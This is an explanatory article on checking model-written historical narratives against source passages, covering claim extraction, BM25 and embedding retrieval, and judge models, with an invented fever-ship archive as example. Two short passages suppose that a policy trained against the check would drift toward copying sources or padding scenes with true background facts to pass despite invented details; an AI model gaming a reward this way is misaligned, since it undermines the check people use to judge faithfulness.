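# Checking generated historical narratives against source passages by retrieval

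## What a grounding check does, with an example

A grounding check tests whether a given body of source text supports each claim in a generated text. Here, the generated text is a historical narrative, a few paragraphs that a language model writes from a topic and perhaps some archival material. The sources might be port records, council minutes or letters. Language models write fluently whether or not the sources support their claims, so readers can judge little from the prose alone. Checking each claim against the sources by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs to do it.

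Models already generate history of this kind. In *Critical Confabulation* (2025), they fill in missing events in historical timelines within limits set by the surviving evidence, and the paper includes provenance tracking in its future work. *ArchiveLens* (2026), a system for exploring historical maps, instructs its model to put the identifier of a source map sheet after every factual claim, so readers know where to look. A grounding check tests whether the sheet supports the claim, which the citation alone can't establish because the same model produced both the claim and the citation.

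### A fever ship

The port in this example and its records are invented. Its archive holds four source passages, which are short stretches of text that a program can search.

| Passage | Source | Date label | Searchable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Harbour log | 3 March 1847 | "The brig Amity came in this forenoon, eleven of her people sick with the fever." |
| P2 | Town minutes | 9 March 1847 | "Resolved, that no vessel be suffered to land persons until the physician has been aboard." |
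| P3 | Burial register | April 1846 | 6 burials |
| P4 | Burial register | April 1847 | 23 burials |

The archive stores the dates as labels, outside the searchable text, so a search for "April 1847" matches nothing in P4.

Suppose a language model writes a paragraph about the port in the spring of 1847, and a program extracts five claims from it. A claim is one checkable statement, worded so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the narrative.

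- **C1, a stated claim:** the brig Amity arrived with eleven people sick with fever. P1 contains this in nearly the same words.
- **C2, a paraphrased claim:** the town barred ships from putting passengers ashore before a medical inspection. P2 has the same content in different words. In fact the claim and the resolution have no content word in common.
- **C3, a combined claim:** April burials rose almost fourfold in a year. This follows from P3 and P4 together (23 divided by 6 is about 3.8), and neither passage states it.
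- **C4, an interpretive claim:** the town made the rule because of the sickness on the Amity. Claims of this type concern cause, motive or significance, and the sources make them plausible without settling them. The resolution came six days after the ship, but it does not name her.
- **C5, an invented claim:** the harbour master wept as the sick were carried off. Nothing in the archive mentions a harbour master, or anyone weeping.

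C1, C2 and C3 should pass the check, and C5 should fail. Whether C4 should pass depends on how strictly "support" is defined.

### Supported and true

A claim is supported if the source text states it or strongly implies it. In *VeriTrail*, a method for detecting unsupported content, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) say that a careful reader should arrive at the whole claim naturally, without making assumptions or using outside knowledge. For example, if the articles given to their human annotators did not contain the fact that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States, the annotators had to label that claim "insufficient evidence", however sure they were that it was true.

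So a true claim can lack support. The harbour master may have wept, but C5 fails because these records don't show it. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that an encyclopedia claim may be true even when the cited page does not support it, though a reader cannot confirm it there. A claim can also be fully supported and false, as C1 would be if the keeper of the harbour log miscounted the sick. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports a case in Wikipedia where one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd. Each number has a source, but at most one can be right for the same year and measure. A grounding check does not help decide which source to trust, which is part of a historian's ordinary work.

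Even people find it hard to tell strong implication from weak. Five annotators labelled the news claims in the *VeriTrail* study, and their agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.68 on claims where no annotator reported uncertainty. C4 is one of the unclear cases. Metropolitansky and Larson's rules don't count a weakly implied claim as fully supported, so most annotators would probably reject C4, though a historian might write the same sentence without hesitation. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026), in *HistoRAG*, argue more generally that the usual retrieval systems carry assumptions from factual question-answering that conflict with how interpretive disciplines work.

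A check can make two kinds of error. A *false rejection* is a supported claim that the check marks as unsupported, as when it rejects C2 because the wording differs too much from the town minutes. A *false acceptance* is an unsupported claim that the check marks as supported, as when it accepts C5. Metropolitansky and Larson measured both for a standard retrieving check built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On claims from summaries of novels, the check rejected about 17% of the supported claims and accepted about 30% of the unsupported ones. On answers drawn from news articles, it rejected about 10% of the supported claims and accepted about 43% of the unsupported ones. Neither set is historical material and the model is old, so the exact rates will not carry over to a port archive.

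Both rates are necessary, because either one alone is easy to make perfect. INFUSE, an older method in the same comparison, accepted no unsupported claims on the news data, but it also rejected 99.7% of the supported ones.

### Split, retrieve, judge

The check has three steps. First, a program splits the narrative into claims, which are C1 to C5 in the port example. Second, a program called a *retriever* ranks source passages by their relevance to each claim and selects the top few, which form the *packet*. Third, a *judge*, usually another language model, reads the claim and its packet and decides whether the packet supports the claim.

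C1 shares the words "brig", "Amity", "eleven", "people", "sick" and "fever" with P1, so almost any retriever will rank P1 first, and the judge has little left to do. No passage supports C5, but the retriever always ranks some passage first, and here it is very likely to be P1 because of the word "sick". The judge then has to detect that a passage about sick people arriving doesn't mention a harbour master. For C3, the packet has to include both burial entries, because neither alone supports a comparison.

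The judge reads only the packet, so when it marks a claim as unsupported, it has established only that those few passages do not support it. The check then treats this as a finding about the whole archive. If the retriever missed a passage that supports the claim, the check will be wrong even if the judge made no mistake.

The judge can avoid that risk by reading everything, and with four passages it should. But Petroni and colleagues searched 134 million web articles, cut into about 906 million passages, and no model can read that much for each claim. Cost matters even for much smaller collections. The news collection in the *VeriTrail* study had 1,479 articles, or 1.19 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Giving all of it to Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $3.37 per claim, more than the $2.41 for human annotation. Retrieving 15 passages and giving them to GPT-4o cost $0.04.

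Reading everything was also less accurate there than retrieving passages, scoring 49.8 out of 100 against 75.1 on a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. But the two approaches used different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*. They gave five openly available models claims together with the correct evidence, then added irrelevant text (from Wikipedia's article on llamas) to bring the total length to between about 2,000 and 16,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew, and it tended to be worst when the evidence was somewhere in the middle. On one set of Wikipedia claims, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time with the evidence alone, but 52% of the time, about chance for two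 possible answers, with the same evidence halfway through 16,000 tokens. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B was barely affected, scoring 83% with the evidence in the same position.

The pattern seems to continue at greater lengths, though the evidence there comes from answering questions rather than checking claims. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that accuracy falls sharply for models that read the full text as it approaches 128,000 tokens, while retrieval stays far more stable. However, *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions on complete novels, found that supplying the whole book can easily beat multi-step retrieval if the model can actually handle that length. Gemini 2.5 Pro could, but most of the models tested could not. The arguments for retrieval based on size and cost therefore seem stronger than the one based on accuracy, which depends on the model and may well weaken as models improve.

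Retrieval has its own drawback, which is serious for historical work. When Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann searched their sources with 1970s vocabulary, they retrieved no passages from the 1950s.

### Where the method comes from

In *Automated Historical Fact-Checking by Passage Retrieval, Word Statistics, and Virtual Question-Answering*, Kobayashi, Ishii and colleagues (2017) applied an early version of the check to history. They tested statements from the world history papers of Japan's standardized university admissions test against school textbooks and Wikipedia. Their program relied mostly on which names and words occur together. It classified 74.2% of 1,112 statements correctly, whereas answering "false" every time would have scored 64.7%. The researchers also examined 137 true statements by hand and found that for 94% of them, a single paragraph contained every name in the statement.

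That figure overstates how well the method works on narratives. Most exam statements describe a single event, so one paragraph is usually enough to check them, whereas a narrative will also contain claims like C3 and C4. Comparing names also misses some errors. In one false exam statement, the Almoravid dynasty overthrew the Almohad Caliphate, when in fact the Almohads overthrew the Almoravids. The true and false versions contain the same names, so the program could not tell them apart.

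A year later, FEVER turned retrieving and judging into a standard task with a large shared dataset. Annotators wrote 185,445 short claims from Wikipedia sentences, altered many of them, and labelled each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. Their own system retrieved five documents, picked five sentences from them and passed these to a model that chose the label. It labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but often without finding the correct evidence. When that was also required, its score fell to 31.87%.

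Thorne and colleagues then examined 961 of the failures. In 58% of them, the search had found no correct evidence. In about 14%, the evidence was suitable but the judging model gave the wrong verdict. The components are long out of date, but the lesson that wrong verdicts often start with the search has held up better.

FEVER tested claims that people had written for the purpose. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined when model-generated text is "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* is attributable to a source text *P* if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". Their main example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph gives his date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date, November 1968, but not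 his age. The claim still counts as attributable because the subtraction is easy. By the same reasoning, C3 is supported even though no burial register contains the word "fourfold". Rashkin and colleagues left the reliability of the source to separate measures.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied this test to four commercial search engines that answered in prose with citations (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). They put 1,450 queries to each and had people judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers date from February and March 2023, so the numbers apply to the first generation of these products, not current ones.

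The audit also found that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this, because a sentence copied from a web page is almost certain to be supported by that page but is often irrelevant.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

A model can learn this sort of copying through reinforcement learning. The model in training, known as the *policy*, produces many texts, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that highly rewarded kinds of text become more likely. A *faithfulness gate* is a rule that gives the main part of the reward only to texts that pass the grounding check. When people use the check only as a score, a false rejection of C2 just makes one narrative look worse than it is. With a gate, the same error withholds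 the main part of the reward from a policy that put the town's resolution into modern English, while a policy that copied out the minutes receives it. Over many thousands of texts, one would expect the policy to drift towards copying, though this is inferred from how the reward works, not measured. By the same reasoning, if the judge keeps accepting C5, training would reward unsupported details such as the harbour master's weeping.

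## Splitting a narrative into claims that can be checked

The retriever and the judge work only with the claims that come out of the first step, so any mistake made there carries through to the verdict. Suppose the model's paragraph about the port reads like this:

> In March 1847 the brig Amity arrived with eleven people sick with fever, and the harbour master wept to see them carried off. Because of this sickness, the town barred ships from putting passengers ashore before a medical inspection. It was a cruel spring. The following month, burials were almost four times what they had been a year earlier.

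An extraction program, now usually a language model with written instructions, first selects the sentences that contain something to check. It drops "It was a cruel spring" because that is a judgement that port records can't confirm or refute. Next, it replaces expressions that depend on the rest of the paragraph, so "the following month" becomes April 1847 and "a year earlier" becomes April 1846. Without the year, a true claim that there were 23 burials "in April" could be compared with the register entry for 1846 and falsely rejected.

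The program then splits the remaining text into claims. The second sentence contains both the town's rule (C2) and the reason for it (C4). The program must keep words such as "because", "almost" and "perhaps", and attributions such as "according to the harbour log", with the claims they modify.

It seems better to resolve references to the surrounding text before splitting a sentence into claims. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared facts extracted by models with facts written by people for the same 635 sentences. The best configuration used this order and scored 81.8 out of 100. However, the score measures shared words, so losing a "because" would barely lower it.

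Filling in context can turn one error into many. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, extracted 1,337 claims by hand from generated news stories, adding times and places wherever the story made them clear. Among the stories written by GPT-4o, they counted 3 stories with a time error but 40 claims with one. A wrong year in the first sentence of the port narrative could make most of its claims fail.

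### From every fact to checkable facts

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to score biographies written by language models. It split a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which added steps to clarify vague references and discard irrelevant claims, and checked the remaining claims using Google searches instead of Wikipedia.

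SAFE and FActScore both extracted every claim, checkable or not. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example about Longwood House, which SAFE split into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. The first would be true of any building and the last is an opinion, yet each counts as much as a claim about a date. FActScore also left pronouns unresolved, so a judge would receive a claim about "his" film credits without a name.

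Song and colleagues' alternative, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes "a single event or state" with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. The program processes each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. When three people compared its claims with SAFE's, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

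Historical writing contains many claims of this kind. VeriScore extracted 1.90 per sentence from model-written answers to questions from AskHistorians, a history forum on Reddit, compared with 2.08 in biographies and 0.03 in creative stories. But some historical sentences can't be split into short facts without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues mention the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment was for serious misconduct and not for political disagreements. The claim would no longer be about a precedent if it were split. C4 is a small claim of the same type.

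VeriScore is also too cautious, according to measurements by Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They applied four methods to 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, including their own method, Claimify, and another called DnD. Claimify selects checkable content, resolves ambiguity and then splits it into claims. DnD splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.

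| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable content captured | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

The claims VeriScore extracts almost always follow from the text, but they leave out 44% of what could be checked, so that part goes unchecked. If the harbour master's tears were in the missing part, C5 would stay in a narrative that passes, which has the same effect as a false acceptance.

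For the last column, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the results. In about a fifth of cases, the missing context changed the verdict or the evidence behind it. Some of these changes are probably noise from searching twice. The researchers also designed the test and the winning method. GPT-4o did most of the scoring, although they agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample they reviewed by hand.

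Claimify drops a sentence entirely if its meaning remains unclear, even when parts of it are checkable. Its instructions cover sentences that could be either reporting someone's view or adding the writer's own, which are common in historical writing. "The council closed the harbour, showing how much it feared the fever" would be an example. Dropping this sentence avoids extracting a claim that the narrative may not make, but it also leaves the closure unchecked.

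More recent accuracy figures are similar. *VetScore* (2026), a check for veterinary answers, compared 120 segments with the claims extracted from them and found problems in 11. Five of these were slight shifts in meaning. Correcting all the faulty splits changed the affected segments' scores by only 0.07 on average.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a claim as a core fact with optional qualifiers such as time, place, cause, sequence and provenance. On long answers about a wide range of subjects, two judging models rated 98.5% and 98.1% of TriQua's claims as following from the text, compared with 97.0% and 95.7% for VeriScore. VeriScore's claims scored slightly higher for being understandable on their own.

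These high scores don't reflect an important kind of loss, which is the loss of stated causes. "The town barred ships from landing passengers" follows from "because of this sickness, the town barred ships from landing passengers", so a program that drops every "because" phrase could score 100% on this test.

### Causes, hedges and attributions

Suppose the program splits C4 into two facts: there was sickness on the Amity, and the town made a rule about landing. P1 supports the first and P2 supports the second, so both pass without any check of whether one led to the other. C4 should fail under the strict definition of support, so losing the "because" produces a false acceptance.

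Splitting can also help expose a false causal claim, if the causal word is kept. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a false medical claim that a gene variant has three effects on neurons, the last being that it causes some of them to degenerate. The model accepted the whole claim, apparently because the first two effects were real. When the claim was split into three, with "causes" kept in the third part, that part failed. This is only one example, but it suggests that the problem is more which words get dropped than splitting itself.

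Newer extraction methods therefore handle relationships explicitly. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model identify the relationships in a sentence before it writes any claims. In TriQua's format, C4 might become the core fact "the town barred ships from landing passengers before an inspection" plus the qualifier "cause: sickness on the Amity". The judge can then accept the rule and reject the cause, so the narrative gets one point out of two. VeriScore requires support for every part of a claim, so the unsupported cause would make the whole claim fail, even though the rule is well documented.

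Splitting a claim into more parts also gives a strict judge more chances to reject it. When Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on short claims with the evidence already supplied, judging each claim whole worked better than any of the splitting methods. One mid-sized model scored 87.6 out of 100 on whole claims and 83.5 with TriQua, but the gap was only 0.3 points with the largest model. Most of the difference came from false rejections, because one failed part was enough to fail the whole claim. However, the test didn't include searching for evidence, which may well be easier with smaller claims.

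Losing a hedge can lead to a false rejection, which is the opposite of the effect of losing a cause. Suppose the narrative adds, "Perhaps the fever had already come ashore." This is a reasonable guess, because the sick arrived in March and burials were high in April. If the program extracts "the fever had already come ashore", the judge should reject it, since the register doesn't give causes of death, so the narrative loses credit for a claim it never made. C3 has a smaller version of the problem. If the program drops "almost", a literal judge might reject "fourfold", which would need 24 burials rather than 23.

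A hedge can also apply to much more text than the words next to it. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) discusses a spoken sentence of 202 words that opens with "I think", which makes all of it an opinion. To split that sentence faithfully, a program would have to copy the hedge into every claim. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) records hedges in a separate field, including the "up to" in a grant of up to a certain sum, and an extraction program could do the same. There is little good data on how often current programs drop hedges. The nearest figure may be the five shifts in meaning among VetScore's 120 segments, but those come from veterinary advice, which presumably uses "perhaps" and "it seems" less often than historical writing does.

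Dropping an attribution from a claim can cause a false acceptance or a false rejection. Suppose that in the narrative the town physician counted eleven sick, and the program keeps only "eleven people were sick". P1 supports that claim, but P1 is the harbour log, and nothing in the archive shows that the physician counted anyone, so this is a false acceptance. Suppose the archive also held a letter in which the Amity's master insisted that his ship was healthy, and a narrative correctly reported what he insisted. If the program kept only "the ship was healthy", the claim would contradict P1 and the check would reject it, even though the letter supports the original statement.

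### Order and emphasis

A narrative can imply things that no single claim in it states. For example, a generated narrative might read, "The town resolved that no ship should land anyone before a physician had been aboard. The brig Amity came in with eleven people sick." The source passages support both sentences, but their order suggests that the rule was already in force when the ship arrived. The town made the rule six days later. Because each claim passes on its own, the check falsely accepts the wrong order.

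Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from this trick. They took 1,303 correct summaries of novels and television episodes, had GPT-4o-mini break each into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a new story in which each event followed the last. They then measured how reliably various checks scored the true summary above the false story, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore scored 50.45. The same model scored 64.23 when it read the whole text without splitting it.

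Their own method, DoveScore, checks the events one by one and then compares their order with the order in the source. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that are reversed. In the port, take three events: the arrival, the rule and the April burials. A narrative that puts the rule first reverses one pair out of three, so its order score is about 0.67. DoveScore multiplies this by the share of events that are correct, so even with all three supported, the result is 0.67 instead of 1. (It scores facts that have no place in time separately and adds them in by weight.)

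This reached 65.25 on the shuffled stories, only one point above reading the whole text. The stories are fiction, and the model was a small one from 2024, so a current model would probably do better with either method. But even a stronger model couldn't detect a wrong order by judging each claim alone, because the claims don't include the order. In the port archive, the dates are also in the labels, so the judge could compare the order only if the packet included them.

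Emphasis is even harder to check. A paragraph might give four sentences to the Amity and half a clause to the burials, or omit the burials, and every claim in it could still pass. A check that starts from the narrative's claims can't detect what the narrative leaves out.

### Checking a whole scene

One alternative is to judge a larger unit, such as a scene. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) reports on a book about Renze's life that OpenAI models drafted in 2025. It has 366 daily entries, each built around one anecdote. The models had a template, two sample entries and a quotation for the day, but not her records. A language model later compared the central scene of each entry with her memoirs, other published writing and notes. The port examples in this table are invented to match Renze's categories.

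| Verdict on the scene | Entries | A similar scene in the port |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 12 | The Amity arrives with eleven people sick |
| Real people or settings, invented scene | 227 | The harbour master weeps as the Amity's sick come off |
| Nothing in the record to tie it to | 108 | A widow hangs black cloth from her window |
| Contradicted by the record | 19 | The Amity arrives with everyone in good health |

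Of the 366 entries, 354 (96.7%) failed, though some of those scenes may have happened without leaving a record. This rate is less surprising because the models had so little material about her life.

The 227 entries in the second row are the most relevant ones for a claim-by-claim check. Suppose an entry about the port says that the Amity was a brig, that she came in on 3 March 1847, that eleven of her people were sick, that they had a fever, that the harbour master wept at the sight, and that the town made its rule six days later. Five of these six claims have support, all but the weeping (C5), so the entry scores 83%. If the pass mark is 80%, it passes. Each further background fact would raise the score despite the invented weeping, and a policy in training could learn to add such facts for that reason. Requiring every claim to pass is stricter, but the scene still passes if the check wrongly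 accepts C5, or if the program discards the weeping as mere colour during selection. Yet the weeping is probably what a reader would remember, and by Renze's standard the scene fails.

The audit rated only scenes, so it is unknown how many of the 227 entries would have passed a claim-level check. Judging by scene also means that an entry can fail outright even if several of its sentences are true, and an editor cannot tell from the verdict which sentence to remove.

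The audit has several weak points. Renze is both its author and its subject. A language model produced the original verdicts, and she ruled on only four points herself. Two other model raters, from a different model family, each rated a sample of 60 entries. Their verdicts on whether a scene was verified matched the original in 95.0% and 98.3% of cases, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost nothing is verified. On the four categories, they matched in 63.3% and 81.7% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.387 and 0.573, or fair to moderate.

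The raters disagreed mostly about the second category. One entry said that she worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote, a software company. Her job there is well documented, but her hours are not. The first rater found nothing to connect the claim to, while both later raters counted Evernote as a real setting. The rules did not define "setting", so the figures of 227 and 108 are much less reliable than the figure of 12.

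Renze also tested whether supplying the record would help. GPT-5.4 rewrote the 60 sampled entries from the original inputs, and none of the scenes could be verified. When it was also given excerpts from her records and told to use only what they supported, 10 could be verified and 50 (83.3%) still failed. The improvement is probably real, but the remaining failures are hard to interpret. The model received only six excerpts of three lines each, chosen by matching keywords from the day's quotation, so it may have had little to build a scene from. An entry that contained no checkable claims also counted as a failure, which penalises a model for following the instruction to say when it lacked information. The raters also saw only excerpts found by keyword, so a scene that her memoirs do support could fail because the search missed the right page.

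## How passages are retrieved, and how paraphrase defeats retrieval

Once the program has listed the claims, it uses each one as a search query. The retriever usually ranks the passages in two ways, by shared words and by similarity of meaning, and merges the two rankings. A slower model then re-scores the top few dozen passages, and the best five or ten go to the judge as the packet. If any stage drops P2, the judge won't receive it, and C2 will probably fail.

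### Ranking by shared words

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, is still the standard way to rank passages by shared words. The score of a passage *d* for a claim *q* is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}\right)$$

The sum runs over the words *t* in the claim. The other symbols are:

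- *f(t,d)*: the number of times the word occurs in the passage
- *|d|* and *L*: the length of the passage in words, and the average length of all passages
- *N* and *n(t)*: the number of passages in the archive, and the number that contain the word
- *k₁*: how much repeated occurrences of a word add to the score (often 1.2)
- *b*: how strongly the formula penalises long passages (often 0.75)

IDF stands for inverse document frequency. It gives rare words more weight, so "Amity" would count for more than "ship" in a port archive.

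In the fever ship example, suppose the program first removes very common words such as "the" and "with". This leaves eight words in P1, seven in P2 and two in each burial entry, an average of 4.75 per passage. C1 shares six words with P1. None of the six appears in any other passage, so each has an IDF of ln(1 + 3.5/1.5), or 1.20. The fraction in the first formula is 0.78, so each word adds 0.94 and P1 scores 5.64. The other three passages score zero.

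C2, the paraphrased claim, shares no content word with P2, which has "vessel" for "ships", "persons" for "passengers" and "physician" for "medical". Every term in the sum is therefore zero, whatever the values of *k₁* and *b*. Reducing words to their stems doesn't help.

C2 scores zero on all four passages, so the program needs a rule for ties. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), which also uses claims as queries, orders tied documents by their identifiers. That rule would put P2 second here, but only because of its number. In an archive of thousands of passages, P2 would rank below every passage that contains "ships" or "passengers", such as a notice about passengers' luggage. Keeping the common words would make the result slightly worse, because P1 contains "the" twice and P2 only once.

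### Ranking by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Searching with embeddings is called dense retrieval. BGE-M3, a widely used model, produces 1,024 numbers for each text. The program computes the embeddings of all passages in advance, then embeds each claim and compares it with them, usually by cosine similarity:

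$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

The top part multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom part divides by their lengths, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Training uses queries paired with relevant passages and makes the embeddings of each pair more similar than those of mismatched texts. The network can therefore learn to associate "ship" with "vessel". With only four passages to choose from, a modern embedding model would probably rank P2 first for C2.

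Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, translated embeddings back into words to see how they match questions with passages. For a question about how many judges serve on the Supreme Court, the resulting words also included "justices", the usual word in the relevant text. But shared words still mattered a great deal. Of the words that a question and its correct passage had in common, 63% were among the 20 strongest words in the question's embedding, compared with 16% before the network was trained for retrieval.

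The same method exposed a weakness with names. In one failed search, "Michael" was in the title of the correct passage but not among the strongest words in its embedding. Ram and colleagues call this "token amnesia", and found that it tends to occur when dense retrieval fails on uncommon names. Historical narratives contain many names that rarely appear in a network's training data. A search for fever aboard the brig Amity could return a passage about fever aboard a different brig, since most of the meaning is the same.

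Not every test has found this problem. Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Are We There Yet?*, compared dense retrieval with word-based search on web queries and looked specifically for failures on rare words. The best dense models passed, and the main objection to them was the amount of computation the embeddings required. But web search is much closer to the usual training data than harbour logs are.

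### Removing the shared words

The best test of paraphrase on historical text comes from classical Arabic poetry. In *What the Query Remembers*, Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026) took 79 queries that each quoted at least three consecutive words from a poem. One of the researchers then replaced the quoted words by hand, keeping the proper names and the meaning. The original and reworded queries differ in roughly the same way as C1 and C2. The table shows how many queries led each system to rank the right poem in its top five.

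| System | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79 | 51 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest embedding model | 68 | 53 |
| gte, a smaller embedding model | 62 | 32 |

BM25 lost 28 poems. The strongest embedding model lost 15, but another, gte, lost more than BM25. The rewriting left names unchanged, which gave BM25 words to match. C2 contains no name, so it is a harder case than many of these poems.

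The test is limited evidence about grounding checks. The researchers wrote the queries themselves, and the task was to find a particular poem rather than a passage that supports a claim. Poetry is also more figurative than council minutes. On a second set of queries, which described what a poem was about with little quotation, BM25 put the right poem in its top five 39.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the strongest embedding model.

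Modern text shows a similar effect. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), BM25 ranked a correct passage first for only 22.7% of the questions in QASPER, a set of human-written questions about scientific papers. Many of these questions evidently don't repeat the wording of the answer.

Other tests favour BM25 because of how their questions were written. Duan and Guo (2026) built *HistoRAG*, a question-answering assistant for scanned books on twentieth-century local history. (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's *HistoRAG* is a different system.) Duan and Guo's language model answered 91.7% of factual questions correctly with passages from BM25 and 72.4% with passages from embeddings. But a program had generated those questions from single passages in the same books, so they probably reused much of the passages' wording. A grounding check tested only on such questions would look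 much better than it is at checking claims like C2.

Word matching also does relatively well on repetitive documents. In *RARE* (2026), dense retrieval beat BM25, but by less on financial, legal and patent documents, where many passages closely resemble each other. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) includes a legal example in which BM25 found every cited paragraph and an embedding model found none in its top five. That example was selected to show the contrast, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Burial registers and council minutes are similarly repetitive, and their entries may differ only in a name or a number.

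### What embeddings get wrong

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (March 2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues reported controlled tests of what raises a passage's score. They started from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence that stated each fact. For each test they made 250 questions, each with two versions of a document that differed in one respect, and checked which version scored higher.

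- **Literal matching:** documents scored higher if they used exactly the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" for "US" instead of "United States" for "US".
- **Position:** the sentence with the answer counted for more at the start of a document than later on.
- **Length:** the answer sentence alone scored higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of the article.
- **Repetition:** extra mentions of the name in the question raised the score, even in sentences without the answer.

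The literal effect was very consistent. Two of the models, Contriever (the version trained on web-search data) and Dragon+, had t-statistics of 14.37 and 16.62, where anything above about 1.97 would count as significant. A t-statistic measures how reliably a difference appears, but it doesn't measure how many places a passage would fall in a ranking.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these effects in pairs of documents. The first document in each pair gave the name from the question twice, followed by a sentence that mentioned it without answering the question. The second had the answer sentence in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeated the title and mentioned mixed reviews, while the second named the publisher in the middle of text about a town in Nigeria.

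The best of eight models, ReasonIR-8B, scored the document with the answer higher in 20 of the 250 pairs (8%). The worst, Contriever without the web-search training, did so in one pair (0.4%). The researchers designed these pairs to be as hard as possible, and most of the models are from before 2024, so ordinary searches will fail far less often.

Still, the second document is similar to a page of town minutes. The council might have discussed a broken pump, a market licence and a drain before the landing rule. If the archive stores the whole page as one passage, the other business will dilute the rule's embedding. Splitting the page into single resolutions should help, but each passage must then include the date and the name of the body that made the resolution.

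### A limit on single embeddings

Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers an embedding needs if a search must be able to return every possible set of *k* passages from an archive of *n*. They required each passage in the set to score at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it. The number of dimensions *d*, meaning the number of numbers in each embedding, must then satisfy

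$$d\geq\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

In the proof, each set of passages needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit in *d* dimensions, so if there are more sets than that, some sets can't be retrieved by any query.

With γ at 0.1, being able to return any ten passages out of a million takes at least 52 dimensions, and any thousand takes at least 3,296. BGE-M3 has 1,024, so this bound alone does not prevent a check from retrieving packets of ten. In practice, though, more dimensions are needed than the bound gives. For any two documents out of 100, the formula gives 4, while vectors optimised directly for the task needed more than 18. However, the theorem assumes that every possible set must be retrievable, and only some of those sets are needed in a real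 archive.

Weller and colleagues then built a simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things one person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. Embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 found almost all of them. In a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model found less than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given all 46 documents at once.

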